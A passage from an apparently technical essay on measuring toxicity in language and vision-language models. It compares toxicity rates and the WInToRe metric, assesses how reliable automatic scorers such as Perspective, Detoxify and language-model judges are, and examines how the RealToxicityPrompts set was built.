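The rate also depends on whether testers score the prompt together with the continuation. If they do, even a model that writes nothing could have a toxicity rate of around 22% on the prompts of Gehman and colleagues, because about 22% of those prompts are themselves toxic. Scoring the two together can also make the rate too low, since a long, courteous prompt can reduce the toxicity score of a short insult that follows it. Testers usually score only the continuation, as in the bus-stop trial, and report results for toxic and non-toxic prompts separately.

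A scorer that reads only the continuation misses toxicity that depends on the prompt. For example, "sent back where they came from" is harmless after "The faulty kettles were" but not after "The family next door should be". Similarly, a text-only scorer can't take the picture into account. A human rater could judge such continuations correctly, and perhaps a language model could too, if the tester shows it both the prompt and the continuation and asks only about the continuation.

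### Refusals, empty replies and gibberish

The formulas treat every reply as an attempt to answer, but models sometimes refuse, return nothing or write nonsense. Suppose a tester collects 1,000 replies, of which 40 are toxic, 360 are harmless answers, 500 are polite refusals and 100 are empty or gibberish. The toxic replies make up 4% of all replies, but 10% of the 400 real answers.

Both numbers are worth having. The 4% is how often someone who sends these prompts gets a toxic reply, and the 10% is how often the model is toxic when it answers. If the developer makes the model more cautious, and it refuses 750 prompts and gives 15 toxic and 135 harmless answers, the first number falls to 1.5% and the second stays at 10%. Users see less toxic text, but the model's answers are toxic just as often. The two 10% figures may not be comparable, though, because the model may now be refusing the worst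 prompts and answering an easier set.

GLaM's developers gave empty continuations a score of zero, because Perspective doesn't accept empty text, and noted that an empty reply could represent a chatbot that declines to respond. Leaving empty replies out instead changes the toxic fraction, because it shrinks the denominator. It changes the toxicity probability only if all k replies to a prompt are empty, since a reply scored zero never counts as toxic. Replacing each empty reply with a fresh sample can raise the toxicity probability, because each new sample could be toxic.

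Gibberish is more troublesome because it is unlikely to score as toxic, so it can make a damaged model look safe. If a defence turns half of a model's replies into gibberish, the toxic fraction may halve even though the other replies are as toxic as before. An adversarial image can also turn some replies into gibberish, and the measured rate then understates the image's effect on the replies that still make sense.

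A milder version of this problem appears in *ToViLaG*, which includes a method for making caption models less toxic. On the model BLIP, the method cut the toxicity probability from about 35% to 5%, but it also lowered an automatic measure of how well the captions match their pictures from 28.2 to 17.5. *ToViLaG* argues that such measures penalize the removal of toxic words, and two human raters who compared 50 pairs of captions found no difference in quality. Fifty pairs are enough to rule out gibberish but may be too few to rule out a modest loss of accuracy.

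The simplest remedy is to sort replies into toxic, harmless, refused, empty and unreadable, and publish the count for each group. Refusals that quote an offensive prompt need a separate note, since the scorer may have labeled them toxic.

### ToViLaG's replacement metric

*ToViLaG* criticizes the expected maximum toxicity and the toxicity probability on four grounds. First, the two metrics describe different aspects of toxicity and can conflict, so a paper has to report both and may confuse its readers. Second, they don't show how many of the k samples were toxic. Third, both depend on k, and the toxicity probability also depends on the threshold. Fourth, they ignore the toxicity of the input, so a model that produces abuse from a harmless input can score the same as one that only repeats abuse from its input.

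Most of this criticism is fair, but the second complaint and half of the third don't apply to the toxic fraction, which counts every toxic sample and has an expected value that doesn't change with k. *ToViLaG* itself defines this metric, under the name "absolute toxicity ratio". *ToViLaG* also overstates the dependence on k when it claims that the toxicity probability approaches 1 as k grows. That is true only if every input has some chance of a toxic reply, and Model B's toxicity probability stays at 3% however large k gets.

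The proposed replacement is WInToRe, short for "Wasserstein-based Hyperparameter Insensitive Toxicity Reflection". Let $u_i$ be the toxicity score of input i. Instead of one threshold, the metric uses a series of M thresholds $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_M$. If $U(\tau)$ is the share of inputs that score above $\tau$, and $\mathrm{TF}(\tau)$ is the toxic fraction at that threshold, then

$$\mathrm{WInToRe} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(U(\tau_m)-\mathrm{TF}(\tau_m)\big)$$

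WInToRe is the share of toxic inputs minus the share of toxic outputs, averaged over all thresholds. It ranges from −1 to 1, and higher is better. A value near 1 means that very toxic inputs led to harmless outputs.

With many evenly spaced thresholds, the formula becomes much simpler. Take a text that scores 0.3 and the hundred thresholds 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99. The score is above thirty of them, so the average of the hundred indicators is 0.30, which is the score itself. The same happens with any other score, to within the gap between two thresholds:

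$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}[s>\tau_m]\;\longrightarrow\; s \quad\text{as } M\to\infty$$

Both $U$ and $\mathrm{TF}$ are averages of such indicators. Since the order of the sums doesn't matter, one can average over the thresholds first, and every indicator turns into a score:

$$\mathrm{WInToRe}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}u_i-\frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k}s_{ij}=\bar u-\bar s$$

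WInToRe is then the average input score $\bar u$ minus the average output score. When two models receive the same inputs, $\bar u$ is the same for both, so the model with the lower average output score ranks higher. This is the same ranking given by the plain average that other papers report.

This casts doubt on the claim that WInToRe also reflects the older metrics. If toxic texts score 0.9 and others 0.05, models A and B both have an average output score of about 0.08, so they have the same WInToRe on the same inputs. Under the older metrics, their toxicity probabilities were 53% and 3%. Using one number avoids the confusion of two that disagree, but in this case it loses the useful information in their disagreement.

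The researchers tested eight captioning models from the early 2020s on 21,559 pornographic, violent and bloody images, with ten captions for each. OFA produced a toxic caption for 3.41% of the images and CLIP-ViL for 0.74%, so CLIP-ViL looks safer by toxicity probability. But OFA looks safer by WInToRe, scoring 90.16 to CLIP-ViL's 88.99 (the paper multiplies the values by 100). The researchers take this as a sign that WInToRe reveals toxicity that the older metric misses.

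It is at least as plausible that CLIP-ViL's average is higher because of small differences among harmless captions. The gap of 1.17 points means that its captions scored about 0.012 higher on average. Suppose one model's captions all score 0.05, while another's score 0.02 in 99% of cases and 0.9 in the remaining 1%. The first model has the higher average (0.05 against about 0.03), but a reader probably wouldn't call any of its captions toxic. Only the distribution of scores would show whether small differences explain CLIP-ViL's higher average.

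The reversal also depends on the mixture of images. CLIP-ViL scores better on both metrics for violent images and for bloody images. The two metrics rank the models differently only for pornographic images, where WInToRe is 91.49 for OFA and 88.18 for CLIP-ViL. Those images make up 40% of the test set. If they made up less than about 7%, and the other two kinds kept the same proportions relative to each other, CLIP-ViL would also have the better overall WInToRe score.

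The choice of metric can also change which defence seems best. *ToViLaG* compared two defences on BLIP: a filter that blocks a list of bad words, and FUDGE, which uses a trained predictor to adjust the odds of each word. The filter gave the lower toxicity probability (27% against 31%), but FUDGE achieved the better WInToRe (84.84 against 78.64). A developer who wants fewer images to produce any toxic caption would pick the filter, while one who wants lower toxicity scores on average would pick FUDGE.

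### Subtracting a text score from an image score

For a captioning model, the input score in WInToRe describes an image and the output score describes a text. *ToViLaG* scored the captions with Perspective and the images with three classifiers that its researchers had trained to recognise pornography, violence and blood. Both scores run from 0 to 1, but they measure different things, so subtracting one from the other gives a number without a clear meaning.

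An image score of 0.9 means that a classifier rates the picture as likely to show, for example, blood. A caption score of 0.1 means that a reader is unlikely to find the words rude. If a news photograph of an injured man scores 0.9 and its caption, "A man lies bleeding beside a bus", scores 0.1, the pair contributes 0.8 to WInToRe. The caption is accurate and decent, but it would be odd to say that the model had removed 0.8 units of toxicity, since the photograph wasn't rude. The image classifiers label between 92% and 99% of test images correctly, but this accuracy doesn't put their scores on the same scale as Perspective's.

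This doesn't affect a ranking of models on the same inputs, because the image scores cancel, but it does affect comparisons between different sets of inputs. A model that writes a harmless caption for every holiday photograph gets a WInToRe close to 0, because the output scores are subtracted from input scores that are already close to 0. BLIP-2, the worst model in the *ToViLaG* test, produced toxic captions for 40% of the images and still got 64.76 out of 100, because the images had high scores. A WInToRe of 0 therefore can't be used as the threshold between good and bad models.

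Subtraction makes more sense when the same scorer judges input and output, as it can when both are text. Even then, the result needs interpretation. In the dataset of Gehman and colleagues, the prompts have an average toxicity score of 0.29, and the original human-written second halves of the sentences average 0.38. The increase of 0.09 seems to come mostly from how the researchers chose and cut the sentences. VLMs add another difficulty because the formula requires a single input score, but their input combines an image and a prompt. The danger may lie in the combination, and there is no obvious way to get one score for it from two separate scores.

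The fourth complaint still needs an answer, because it matters whether a model amplifies what it receives. A simpler way to find out is to subtract the benign baseline from the rate measured with the image. Both rates come from the same scorer and describe the same sort of text, so the difference is how many more toxic replies per hundred the image produces.

### Choosing a rate and reporting it

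The toxic fraction should be the default because it is the easiest to interpret and doesn't change with k. It suits products that show each user one reply. The toxicity probability suits products that offer several replies at once, or cases where an attacker can try repeatedly, provided that k matches the number of replies or attempts. There is no particular reason to use a k of 25 other than that the 2020 paper used it. Testers who have several samples per prompt can report both rates without generating more, and the gap between the rates helps to show whether a model resembles A or B.

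The "any attribute" rate makes sense when a real filter will block a reply for any one of the attributes, and it should be accompanied by a table of the separate attributes. The average score is useful for detecting small shifts, such as those between two versions of a model whose replies rarely cross the threshold, as long as nobody reads it as the share of replies that are toxic. The expected maximum toxicity is less useful because it depends on k and people easily mistake it for a measure of severity. Its main use now is to compare new results with older papers that reported it.

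Whichever rate a paper reports, readers need the formula, the number of prompts and the number of samples per prompt. They also need to know the decoding method and its settings, the length limit, the scorer with its attributes and threshold, and which text the scorer read. The paper should say what happened to refusals, empty replies, gibberish and duplicates. If it used a service such as Perspective, which can change without notice, it should also give the date of scoring.

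Pozzobon and colleagues ask researchers to publish the generated texts and their scores too. Their own study was possible only because several teams had done so. With the individual scores, a reader can calculate any of these rates at any threshold and for any k up to the number of samples drawn.

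## How far the automatic scorers can be trusted

A toxicity rate includes the scorer's mistakes, however carefully it is calculated. Random mistakes mostly blur the differences between models. Mistakes that depend on what a model writes about or how it phrases it are more serious, because they can make one model or attack look worse than another when it isn't.

### How each scorer reaches a verdict

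Perspective API and Detoxify are neural-network classifiers that return a score for each attribute. Perspective runs on Google's servers, so users see the scores but not the model. Detoxify is free software that anyone can download. Its developers trained it on comments from three public competitions run by Jigsaw, which also developed Perspective, so its scores reflect much the same definition of toxicity.

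A guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard or Google's ShieldGemma, is a language model further trained to classify content. The tester gives it a written policy along with the text, and it labels the text as violating the policy or not. To change the definition of toxicity, the tester can rewrite the policy instead of collecting new training data.

A language-model judge is a general-purpose model prompted to rate a text. Its output can be a category or a number. If the model's weights are public, the tester can also use the probability it assigns to the answer "toxic" as the score.

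### Agreement with human raters

Gehman and colleagues checked Perspective before relying on it. Three of them judged 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 texts. Their judgements agreed with Perspective's on 88% of the web documents and 80% of the GPT-2 texts, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.65 respectively. Perspective was trained on human-written comments, and it seems to have been less reliable on machine-written text, which is what a toxicity test scores.

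Percentages of agreement are hard to interpret without knowing how common toxic texts are. If a rater and a scorer each call 10% of texts toxic but choose them at random, they still agree on 82% of the texts, because they both call 81% harmless and 1% toxic. If they each call half of the texts toxic, random choices agree on only 50%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

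where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. An agreement of 80% gives a kappa of 0.6 if both call half of the texts toxic, but about −0.1 if both call 10% toxic. The correlation of 0.65 makes it unlikely that Perspective was guessing on the GPT-2 texts, but the 80% alone wouldn't rule it out.

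Recent studies have mostly tested whether language models score toxicity more accurately than classifiers such as Perspective and Detoxify. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had Grok 4.1 write sentences of varying toxicity and asked 15 people to rate each one from 1 to 7. Ten language models then rated 521 of the sentences using three prompts and four rating scales, which made 120 judge designs. On average, a design's mean rating was 0.16 points away from the human mean. Perspective's mean was 0.82 points below the human mean, and Detoxify's was 1.03 points below.

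This comparison is somewhat unfair to the classifiers. The raters scored how toxic each sentence was, while Perspective estimates how likely a reader is to call it toxic, and the researchers rescaled that probability to the 1–7 scale. Suppose all 15 raters find a sentence slightly rude and give it a 3, and Perspective returns 0.1 because few readers would call it toxic. The rescaled score is 1.6, which counts as 1.4 points too low, although both scores may be reasonable. For a toxicity rate, it matters more whether the scorer and the raters put a text on the same side of the threshold, which an average deviation doesn't measure.

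The averages also hide errors on individual sentences, because ratings that are too high cancel out ratings that are too low. In 83% of the designs, the average error on a single sentence exceeded half a point. Changing only the scale could move a judge's mean rating by as much as 0.93 points. Judges that used a scale from −3 to 3 rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, probably because they treated zero as "neutral" and not as the midpoint between harmless and very toxic. Longer prompts with examples reduced the average deviation from 0.21 to 0.12 points.

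No model was consistently the best judge. Six models each ranked first under at least one of the twelve combinations of prompt and scale, and GLM-5.3 ranked anywhere from first to ninth. Averaging the ratings of three models reduced the deviation by 35%, which is a good reason to use more than one.

Language models also seem to score text in languages other than English better than some classifiers do. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) compared automatic scores with human annotations in nine languages, using texts that models had rewritten to be less toxic. A purpose-built toxicity classifier beat all the language models only in Chinese, and its scores correlated poorly with the annotations in the other languages. GPT-4.1-mini did well in all nine.

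### Judges that react to the word "you"

The evidence on real comments is less favourable to language models. *"You" Is Not Toxic* compares several of them with crowd labels on 1.25 million comments from news sites. The crowd labelled 7.6% of the comments toxic, while Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, labelled 22% toxic when given the same question.

Haiku often flagged harmless comments as toxic when they addressed someone directly. Among comments the crowd considered harmless, it flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related word such as "your", and 51% of those with four or more. A single crowd rater, judged against the others, flagged 6% and 10%. The researchers also replaced "you" with "they" and ran Haiku again. It flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article", but not the version with "they". For clearly harmless replies deep in a thread, the replacement reduced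 the share it flagged from 28% to 20%.

This bias can produce a finding that the human labels don't support. Replies deep in a thread address someone more often, so Haiku's labels show toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, whereas the crowd's labels show it falling by 0.12 points. Giving Haiku more context, by including the comment that each reply answered, made its error larger.

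A similar error could affect a test of VLMs. A model continuing a story about a man at a bus stop mostly writes in the third person, while a chatbot answering a question about the photograph addresses the user as "you". An attack or defence that moves a model from one style to the other might change its measured toxicity rate without changing how often it insults anyone. But the effect may be smaller than in news comments, because Haiku didn't over-flag "you" in tests on conversations between people and chatbots.

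Choosing the judge with the highest kappa doesn't guarantee the right trend. The researchers also compared models after adjusting each one to flag as many comments as the crowd did. A version of Haiku that rated comments from 0 to 100 agreed with the crowd better than Google's Gemma did, with a kappa of 0.31 against 0.26. But the share of comments Haiku flagged still rose with depth, while Gemma's share fell slightly, as the crowd's did.

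### Scores and probabilities

Gehman and colleagues argued that Perspective's scores can be read as probabilities because Jigsaw had calibrated them with isotonic regression. This method adjusts the raw scores, without reversing their order, so that about 70% of texts scoring 0.7 are toxic, and likewise for other scores. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw, according to its own documentation, normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half harmless. Few real collections of text have that mix.

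The two claims are compatible, but the scores are probabilities only for a collection that is half toxic. Let $\pi$ be the share of toxic texts in another collection. If the toxic and harmless texts there otherwise resemble those in Jigsaw's dataset, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a text with score $s$ is toxic:

$$p = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)(1-s)}$$

When half the texts are toxic ($\pi = 0.5$), a text's probability of being toxic, $p$, equals its score, $s$. When only 5% of the texts are toxic, a text that scores 0.5 has a 5% chance of being toxic, and one that scores 0.9 has a 32% chance. At that rate, only a text that scores above 0.95 is more likely to be toxic than not.

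The usual threshold of 0.5 is therefore a convention, and a tester should check it against human labels from the test itself. The tester can't simply use the formula to set a better threshold, because $\pi$ is close to what the test is meant to measure. The average score is even harder to defend as an estimate of the share of text that is toxic, because the scores are calculated as if half of it were.

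*How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of X posts about immigration to the United States, used language models to rate toxicity because Perspective and Detoxify don't measure severity. GPT-4.1-nano matched human ratings better than the small open model Gemma 3 4B, but the researchers used Gemma because GPT-4.1-nano cost nearly ten times as much. A published study may therefore not use the most accurate judge its researchers tested.

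### Long replies

Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, according to Hartmann and colleagues, and its published documentation doesn't mention the limit. The limit is roughly 85 English words, which is more than enough for the 20 tokens that Gehman and colleagues allowed, but many chatbot replies exceed it. If a VLM politely describes a photograph for two paragraphs and insults the people in it in the third, Perspective may score only the polite part.

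Length can also push scores up. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *GLM-130B*, let their language model write up to 128 tokens per continuation but scored only the first complete sentence, because Perspective's scores seemed to increase with sentence length. Their observation is loose, and longer sentences may simply contain more insults. HELM's team also departed from the 2020 procedure, using Perspective's score for one section of each text instead of its score for the whole.

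Scoring only the first sentence makes models with different response styles easier to compare, but it ignores the rest of the reply. A tester could instead score each sentence and keep the highest score, but longer replies have more chances to trigger a false alarm. If a scorer wrongly flags 2% of harmless sentences and its errors are independent, it flags $1-0.98^{10}$, or about 18%, of harmless ten-sentence replies. An attack that only lengthened the model's replies would then appear to make them more toxic. It is safer to give every model and condition the same short length limit and to report reply lengths.

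### Dialects, identity terms and languages

Hartmann and colleagues collected evidence that Perspective disproportionately flagged African-American English, LGBTQ+ content and reclaimed slurs, but missed a lot of hate against marginalised groups. It also rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Outsiders can measure these differences but can't trace their causes, because Jigsaw didn't document who labelled the training data.

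In a test of VLMs, the choice of pictures can change how often these errors occur, because the pictures influence which people the model writes about. Suppose a scorer wrongly flags 10% of harmless captions that mention gay people and 2% of other harmless captions. If 5% of the harmless captions mention gay people, the scorer wrongly flags 2.4% of all harmless captions. If half of them do, it wrongly flags 6%. A test with the second mix of captions would report a higher toxicity rate even if the model never wrote anything offensive.

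This kind of bias doesn't necessarily change the ranking of models that write about the same people in the same way. Gehman and colleagues found that the racial bias in their scores didn't depend on which model had written the text. But a VLM that names people's religion or ethnicity would still have more outputs wrongly flagged as toxic than one that describes everyone as "a person". A developer could lower the measured rate by training the model to mention minorities less often.

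### The same texts, scored again

Jigsaw retrained Perspective over the years, partly to fix errors like these, but users couldn't choose to stay with an older version. Pozzobon and colleagues measured the consequences by rescoring old texts with Perspective. It had labelled 21,744 of the prompts in the dataset of Gehman and colleagues as toxic in 2020, but labelled only 11,676 of the same prompts as toxic in February 2023. That is a fall of 46%, although Pozzobon and colleagues report 49%.

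Many of the changes look like corrections. The score for a sentence about an Indonesian football club fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. The newer version also rated 232 prompts as toxic that the older one had rated as harmless, and the largest increases were for prompts that contained slurs or swear words, some hidden inside longer words. The newer version seems better in some respects, but its scores aren't comparable with the old ones.

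In April 2023, the team also rescored the texts of all 37 models on HELM, which had been public for only about six months. The toxic fraction changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd when its toxic fraction fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped three places although its fraction stayed at 10.1%. Many models were within about a percentage point of each other, so the ranks exaggerate the changes in the scores. Rescoring hardly affected the models with the lowest toxicity, many of which came from Cohere, where the researchers worked.

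Rescoring can also change which defence looks best. A 2022 paper compared a new method, UDDIA, with older ones and took the older methods' results from a 2021 paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the same texts, UDDIA's expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. The older methods' results also fell, but not all by the same proportion. Relative to the others, UDDIA looked worse than in the published comparison, and extra training on non-toxic text looked better.

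Old and new Perspective scores aren't comparable. Perspective rated about 22% of the prompts as toxic in 2020 and about 12% in 2023. A researcher who copied the prompts word for word, scored the copies in 2023 and used the 2020 paper's 22% as a baseline would have seen the toxicity rate fall by nearly half, even though the text was identical. Multiplying the old rates by a constant doesn't fix this, because scores fell sharply for some kinds of text and rose for others.

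Rescoring old continuations without rescoring their prompts causes a subtler error. Studies that separate toxic from non-toxic prompts have mostly taken those labels from the 2020 release. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored only the continuations from five early language models, the toxicity rates fell for both groups of prompts. The rates rose again after they rescored the prompts too, especially for toxic prompts. The prompts that Perspective still scored as toxic were probably more offensive on average than those it no longer did.

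Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring every text in a comparison at the same time. If earlier researchers didn't release their texts, later researchers can't safely compare new rates with the published ones. For public benchmarks, they suggest keeping a control set and rescoring it whenever a new model is added. If the control scores change, the organisers should rescore all the earlier models.

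### Training and grading with the same scorer

Developers have used Perspective both to filter toxic text from training data and to evaluate the resulting models. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used it for filtering and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. If Perspective wrongly flags text in a dialect as toxic, filtering removes that text, and the trained model may understand and write the dialect less well. Evaluating the model with Perspective can't reveal this loss, because Perspective gives lower toxicity scores when the dialect is absent.

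The same problem affects defences. Suppose a model writes open insults in 8% of its replies and veiled ones in 4%, and the scorer detects only the open ones. A developer who trains the model to get low scores might reduce open insults to 1% while veiled ones rise to 6%. The measured rate would fall from 8% to 1%, but the true rate would fall only from 12% to 7%. A scorer with different errors, or a person who read some of the replies, would probably detect the veiled insults.

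Detoxify is not independent enough to serve as that second scorer, since its training data came from Jigsaw's competitions. Judges can also be too closely related to the models they grade. In a separate task, Vaugrante and Hagendorff asked models to check answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written to difficult questions. Almost all of Gemini 3.7 Flash's mistakes were wrong answers that it accepted as correct. The researchers suggest that it may favour answers from another Google model, although it could be lenient with every model. Toxicity testers can avoid this possible bias by using a judge from a different developer than the model being tested.

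### Correcting a rate for scorer error

If a tester knows how often the scorer is wrong, a simple correction is available. The scorer's sensitivity, $q$, is the share of toxic texts that it flags. Its specificity, $r$, is the share of harmless texts that it leaves alone. If the true toxicity rate is $R$, the measured rate is the share of correctly flagged texts plus the share of false alarms:

$$M = qR + (1-r)(1-R)$$

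Suppose a scorer has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90, and 10% of a model's replies to an ordinary photograph are toxic. The scorer flags 8.5% of all replies correctly and 9% by mistake, so the measured rate is 17.5%. If an adversarial image raises the true rate to 30%, the scorer flags 25.5% correctly and 7% by mistake, and the measured rate is 32.5%. The measured rate therefore rises by a factor of about 1.9 when the true rate triples.

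Solving the equation for $R$ gives the correction:

$$R = \frac{M-(1-r)}{q+r-1}$$

The correction turns measured rates of 17.5% and 32.5% back into 10% and 30%. It can also be used to partly check the error rates. With a specificity of 0.90, even a model that is never toxic should have a measured rate of about 10%. A measured rate of 4% would give a negative corrected rate, which means the specificity on these texts must be higher than 0.90.

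False alarms matter most when toxic texts are rare, as they were in the news comments. The crowd called 7.5% of the comments in one sample toxic. Haiku flagged 65% of those and about 19% of the harmless ones, which gave a measured rate of 22%. The crowd considered nearly four in five of the flagged comments harmless.

The correction works only if the scorer's error rates are the same on the texts under test as on the texts used to measure them. An attack can break this assumption by changing the kind of text the model writes. Suppose one adversarial image makes the model address the user constantly without making it more toxic, and the scorer's specificity drops to 0.75. Suppose another makes it express polite contempt, which the scorer detects only 40% of the time. The last column of the table shows what happens if the tester applies the old rates of 0.85 and 0.90 to every case.

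| Image | True rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Measured rate | "Corrected" rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 10% | 0.85 | 0.90 | 17.5% | 10% |
| Attack with unchanged error rates | 30% | 0.85 | 0.90 | 32.5% | 30% |
| Attack that makes the model say "you" | 10% | 0.85 | 0.75 | 31% | 28% |
| Attack that draws polite contempt | 30% | 0.40 | 0.90 | 19% | 12% |

The attack that draws polite contempt triples toxicity, but it appears far less effective than the attack that makes the model say "you", which has no effect on toxicity. A scorer that ignored "you" and detected contempt would reverse this ranking. In such a case, the ranking depends on the scorer, and the correction does not fix the wrong order.

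*"You" Is Not Toxic* reports that the correction failed on real data. Applied to Haiku's labels, it more than doubled the false rise in toxicity with reply depth, from 0.93 to 2.02 percentage points per level. The correction subtracts the same false-alarm rate at every depth, but Haiku's false alarms become more common at greater depths. It then divides every remaining difference by $q+r-1$, about 0.46 for Haiku, which enlarges the false rise along with any real one.

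A better method is to have people label a random sample of replies from every condition, including the benign baseline. The tester then subtracts the scorer's toxicity rate on the sample from the human rate and adds the difference to the scorer's rate on all replies. Suppose the scorer flags 310 of 1,000 replies to the image that makes the model say "you". People read a random 200 of the 1,000 and call 20 toxic, while the scorer flagged 62 of the same 200. The difference is −42 out of 200, or −21 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 10% instead of 31%.

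This estimate is right on average however biased the scorer is, because the human labels come from the same condition as the scores they correct. A better scorer makes the estimate more precise, because its scores differ from the human labels less often and by smaller amounts. *"You" Is Not Toxic* describes a more elaborate version that selects the most informative comments for people to label. A thousand human labels were enough to rule out the rise that Haiku's scores had shown. But the method treats the human labels as correct, so it can't fix a biased group of raters or a vague definition of toxicity.

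### After Perspective closes

Perspective closes on December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw won't help users move to another tool. After that date, nobody will be able to check an old Perspective score or use Perspective to score a new model's outputs. Other researchers can still test a paper's conclusions by scoring its texts with a different tool, if the paper published them. They can't verify a toxicity rate published without the texts, or compare it directly with rates from any other scorer.

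Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including the prompts of Gehman and colleagues. They collected the scores between May and August 2026 and dated each one because Perspective provides no version number. The archive covers toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats. It contains identifiers instead of the texts, so matching a score to its text requires the original dataset, and some of those texts may no longer be online.

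Researchers can use the archive to see how a new scorer differs from Perspective on the same texts, or to label an old set of prompts with scores from a single period. But they can't use it to recover the scores of 2020 or 2023, or to find out how Perspective would have scored a new VLM's replies. A model trained to imitate the archived scores would learn Perspective's biases too. Hartmann and colleagues recommend the archive only for historical comparison.

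Detoxify is the closest substitute for Perspective. A team can save the exact version it used and get the same scores years later. Detoxify also shares much of Jigsaw's approach, which makes it suitable for studies that continue earlier work but is also the main argument against it. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen.

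OpenAI's moderation service is free and needs no setup. But its thirteen categories are fixed, and OpenAI can change the underlying model while keeping the same name, so researchers who switch to it would again depend on a company's decisions. It may also have undocumented faults. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective's errors are so well known partly because Jigsaw published unusually detailed information about it.

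Guard models with public weights avoid that dependence, and their written policies can separate toxicity from hate speech or dangerous advice. But two teams can use the same guard model with different policies and measure different things. Hartmann and colleagues warn that researchers track prompts no more carefully than they tracked models, and conclude that no available classifier both gives reproducible results and measures something clearly defined.

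General-purpose judges can follow a detailed definition, explain a verdict and, in some cases, look at the picture. They also came closest to the human ratings in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's test. But they can be expensive, and their verdicts change with the prompt, the scale and the model. Verdicts also change when the same judge repeats a test. When the researchers had Haiku label the same news comments again, 2.4% of its verdicts changed. A company can also withdraw a closed model, as Google is doing with Perspective.

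For most new tests, an open-weight guard model or judge seems the best choice, if the team saves the exact version and publishes the full prompt and settings. Running Detoxify as well takes little extra effort and allows rough comparison with older work. Neither scorer should replace human labels on a sample from each condition. Those labels are slow and expensive to collect, and reading abuse for hours can harm raters, so a team should limit the sample to what the correction needs and let raters stop when they want to.

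## Choosing the prompts and images

A toxicity rate only describes how a model responds to the test inputs, even if the scorer is perfect. Many testers take their prompts from RealToxicityPrompts (Gehman et al., 2020) and add their own images.

### How Gehman and colleagues built their prompts

Gehman and colleagues started from about 8 million English web pages that Reddit users had linked to in reasonably popular posts. They cut the pages into sentences, dropped any shorter than 64 characters or longer than 1,024, and scored the rest with Perspective. They then sampled 25,000 sentences from each of four score ranges (0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75 and 0.75 to 1), for a total of 100,000. They split each sentence in the middle, using the first half as the prompt and keeping the second half as the human-written continuation. About 99,000 prompts remained after they removed non-English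 text and very long prompts.

The sentences were sampled equally from the four toxicity ranges because toxic text is rare. Only 2.1% of the web pages scored 0.5 or higher, so a random sample would have contained few toxic sentences. In the finished set, about half of the original sentences are toxic.

This also affects the prompts labelled non-toxic. About 50,000 full sentences scored as toxic, but only 21,744 prompts did. At least 27,000 of the 77,272 non-toxic prompts, or about 35%, must therefore come from toxic sentences. For example, "The man at the front of the queue turned round and said" is harmless, but it could have been cut from a sentence that ended in an insult. Such prompts probably lead models to write toxic text more often than the average harmless sentence would.

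### Why the rate doesn't apply to ordinary use

Each of the four toxicity score ranges supplies about a quarter of RealToxicityPrompts, but ordinary web text has a very different mix. Suppose a model writes toxic continuations for 1%, 2%, 4% and 9% of the prompts in the four ranges. Its toxicity rate on RealToxicityPrompts is 4%. If the four ranges make up 90%, 7%, 2% and 1% of ordinary web text, its rate on web text is about 1.2%.

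Even the 1.2% would apply only to half-sentences from web pages, which people rarely send to a VLM. They are more likely to upload a photograph and ask about it. Gehman and colleagues had applications such as autocomplete in mind, where an unfinished sentence is a realistic input. Surana and colleagues overstate the set's scope when they call it "representative of real-world text distribution". The set is suitable for comparing models on the same provocative prompts, but not for estimating how often users will see toxic text.

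### The challenging subset

Many studies use only the set's "challenging" prompts. Gehman and colleagues generated 25 continuations of each prompt with each of five language models: GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and two configurations of CTRL. They called a prompt challenging if every model produced at least one continuation that scored 0.9. This left 1,225 prompts, about 1.2% of the set. Only 327 prompts still met this test when it also included every version of GPT-2 that the researchers had tried to make less toxic.

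Later papers sometimes describe these prompts incorrectly. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) says they are "intentionally designed" to elicit toxic text, but the researchers selected them from ordinary web text because they had that effect. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) calls them non-toxic, but Gehman and colleagues found that they tended to be toxic themselves. The harmless ones often contained an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of". The number of prompts also varies between papers; *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026), for example, uses about 1,199. Testers should therefore publish the identifiers of the prompts they used.

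The selection rule favours prompts that provoked all five models fairly reliably. If model m has a chance $q_m$ of writing a continuation that scores at least 0.9, a prompt's chance of selection is

$$\prod_{m=1}^{5}\left[1-(1-q_m)^{25}\right]$$

This chance is 69% when $q_m$ is 10% for every model, and about 1% when $q_m$ is 2%. At 10%, nine in ten continuations are milder, so a prompt can be called "challenging" even if most replies to it aren't toxic.

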